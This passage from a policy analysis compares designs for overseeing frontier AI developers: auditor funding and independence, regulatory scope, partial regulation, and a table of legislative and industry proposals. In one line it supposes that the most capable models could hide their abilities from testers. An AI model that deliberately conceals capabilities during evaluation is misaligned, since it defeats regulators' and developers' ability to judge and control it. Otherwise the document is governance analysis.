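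Suppose an auditor needs $30 million a year for specialists and equipment, however many developers it audits, plus $10 million for each developer, and the developers split the total cost equally.

| Developers | Auditors | Cost to each developer | Income an auditor loses if one client leaves | Developers affected if one auditor loses its licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | $17.5 million | 25% | All 4 |
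| 4 | 2 | $25 million | 50% | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | 4 | $40 million | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| 40 | 10 | $17.5 million | 25% | 4 of 40 |

A single auditor for four developers is cheap and can resist pressure from any one client, but the government could hardly cancel its licence because no other auditor would remain. With four auditors, any one would be easy to replace, but each would depend entirely on one client. If there were 40 developers and ten auditors, each developer would pay no more than if four developers shared a single auditor, and the government could cancel one licence and still have nine auditors.

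Few organisations can examine a frontier model properly, and this will soon be a problem for Illinois. The state will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The SI Force's deadline comes much sooner. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot in its methods could affect two of the three leading developers.

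The government could make auditors less dependent on developers by assigning the auditors and paying them from a common fund. A developer then couldn't dismiss an auditor for being strict. This would give up much of the market that Ball and Hadfield want, but a market with only four clients would be small anyway.

Auditors could also find clients elsewhere. Hadfield's scheme would cover other uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and thousands of companies might need such software checked. An auditor that earned 90% of its income from this work could afford to lose a frontier developer as a client. But it might know much less about frontier models than a specialist would. The big consulting firms that could do this work may also hope to sell developers other services.

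### Covering more developers

A government could instead regulate more developers by lowering the threshold. With 20 developers, a regulator could learn how long a routine test usually takes, and no single developer would fund much of the regulator's budget.

The regulator would learn less about the frontier. If only the four most capable models can hide their abilities from a tester, the other 16 developers have no experience with that problem. Their evidence would help most with ordinary matters, such as how many people it takes to review agents' logs, and with dangers that the leading developers had faced a year earlier.

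Compliance costs could greatly reduce competition. If full compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $100 million. Some smaller companies would give up or sell to a leader, which would leave the industry more concentrated. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that applying the rules too broadly could also hold back the use of AI in the rest of the economy.

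Covering more developers would also spread the regulator's experts more thinly and reduce safety. Lighter duties for smaller developers would avoid most of this problem. The original FRONTIER Act varied its requirements with a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A regulator might ask the 16 smaller developers only to run one standard test a year and report incidents on the same form as everyone else. It would then have 20 comparable results at little cost, and could keep its staff focused on the frontier developers.

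### Regulating only part of the industry

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite suggested that a government might regulate only some of the firms in an industry. Comparing them with the unregulated firms would make it easier to spot a wasteful or captured regulator. The regulated firms would also limit how badly the others could behave, since customers could switch to them.

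American telephone regulation once worked somewhat like this. For years the government controlled AT&T's long-distance prices much more tightly than those of its smaller rivals, MCI and Sprint. A customer who thought a rival charged too much could go back to AT&T.

People can't protect themselves from a pandemic by switching AI companies. Suppose a safety rule halves each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, from 1% a year to 0.5%. If the rule covers all four developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years is 9.5%. If it covers only two, the chance is 14%.

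The regulator would learn very little from taking that extra risk. With two regulated developers and two unregulated ones, the p-value can't go below one in six. The unregulated developers might also adopt the rule voluntarily to avoid being regulated next.

The effect on competition would be just as bad. If the rule delayed releases, customers would tend to move to the companies that nobody was checking. Choosing the two by lottery would be fairer than letting officials choose, but the companies picked would still have a reasonable complaint.

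Ball's scheme would divide the industry into certified and uncertified developers, and he wants it to compete with the existing system of lawsuits. Because developers would choose whether to join, a difference in violation rates, say 4% for certified developers and 9% for the others, could be due to the certifiers or to careful developers being more likely to join.

A safer version would regulate every developer but vary the method. For example, government evaluators could test models at two developers while private auditors did so at the other two, and the teams could swap after a year. All four developers would have to meet the same standard throughout. If the government team found serious problems that the private auditors had missed in the same models, that would be useful evidence even with only four developers, because it wouldn't require comparing the developers.

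### How the designs compare

A public regulator with its own evaluators seems the best basis for overseeing three or four developers, because it wouldn't depend on any of them for funding or access. It would still need outsiders to check its work, and private auditors are better suited to that role than to being the only evaluators. An industry-funded body could work if the law fixed its fees and kept companies out of decisions about individual models, but it would then be much like a public regulator that pays higher salaries.

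| Design | Comparison | Evidence | Capture | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government evaluators (SAFE AI Act) | One agency sees every developer | Covers internal models, but most powers start after 18 months | No developer controls the budget | Common standards, though emergency orders may target one firm |
| Public regulator with private verifiers (MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts) | Harder if verifiers use different tests | Depends on the verifiers' skill and access | Verifiers may depend on one or two clients | MONITOR decides model by model; FRONTIER has no binding federal standard |
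| Industry-funded body (Hassabis, Thomas) | Same tests for every member | Tests shortly before release miss internal use | One member may pay half the budget | Members help write rules that affect their rivals |
| Licensed certifiers (Ball, Hadfield) | Each certifier sees only a few developers | Too few events to judge a certifier by results | Developers can choose a lenient certifier | Standards may differ between certifiers |
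| Covering more developers | Better for routine practices than for the frontier | More ordinary incidents to study | No single developer matters as much | Broad rules, but heavy for small firms unless duties vary |
| Regulating part of the industry | At best a one in six p-value with four developers | Little, in return for more risk to the public | Unregulated firms may expose a bad regulator, but every firm will lobby for exemption | Similar firms face different rules |
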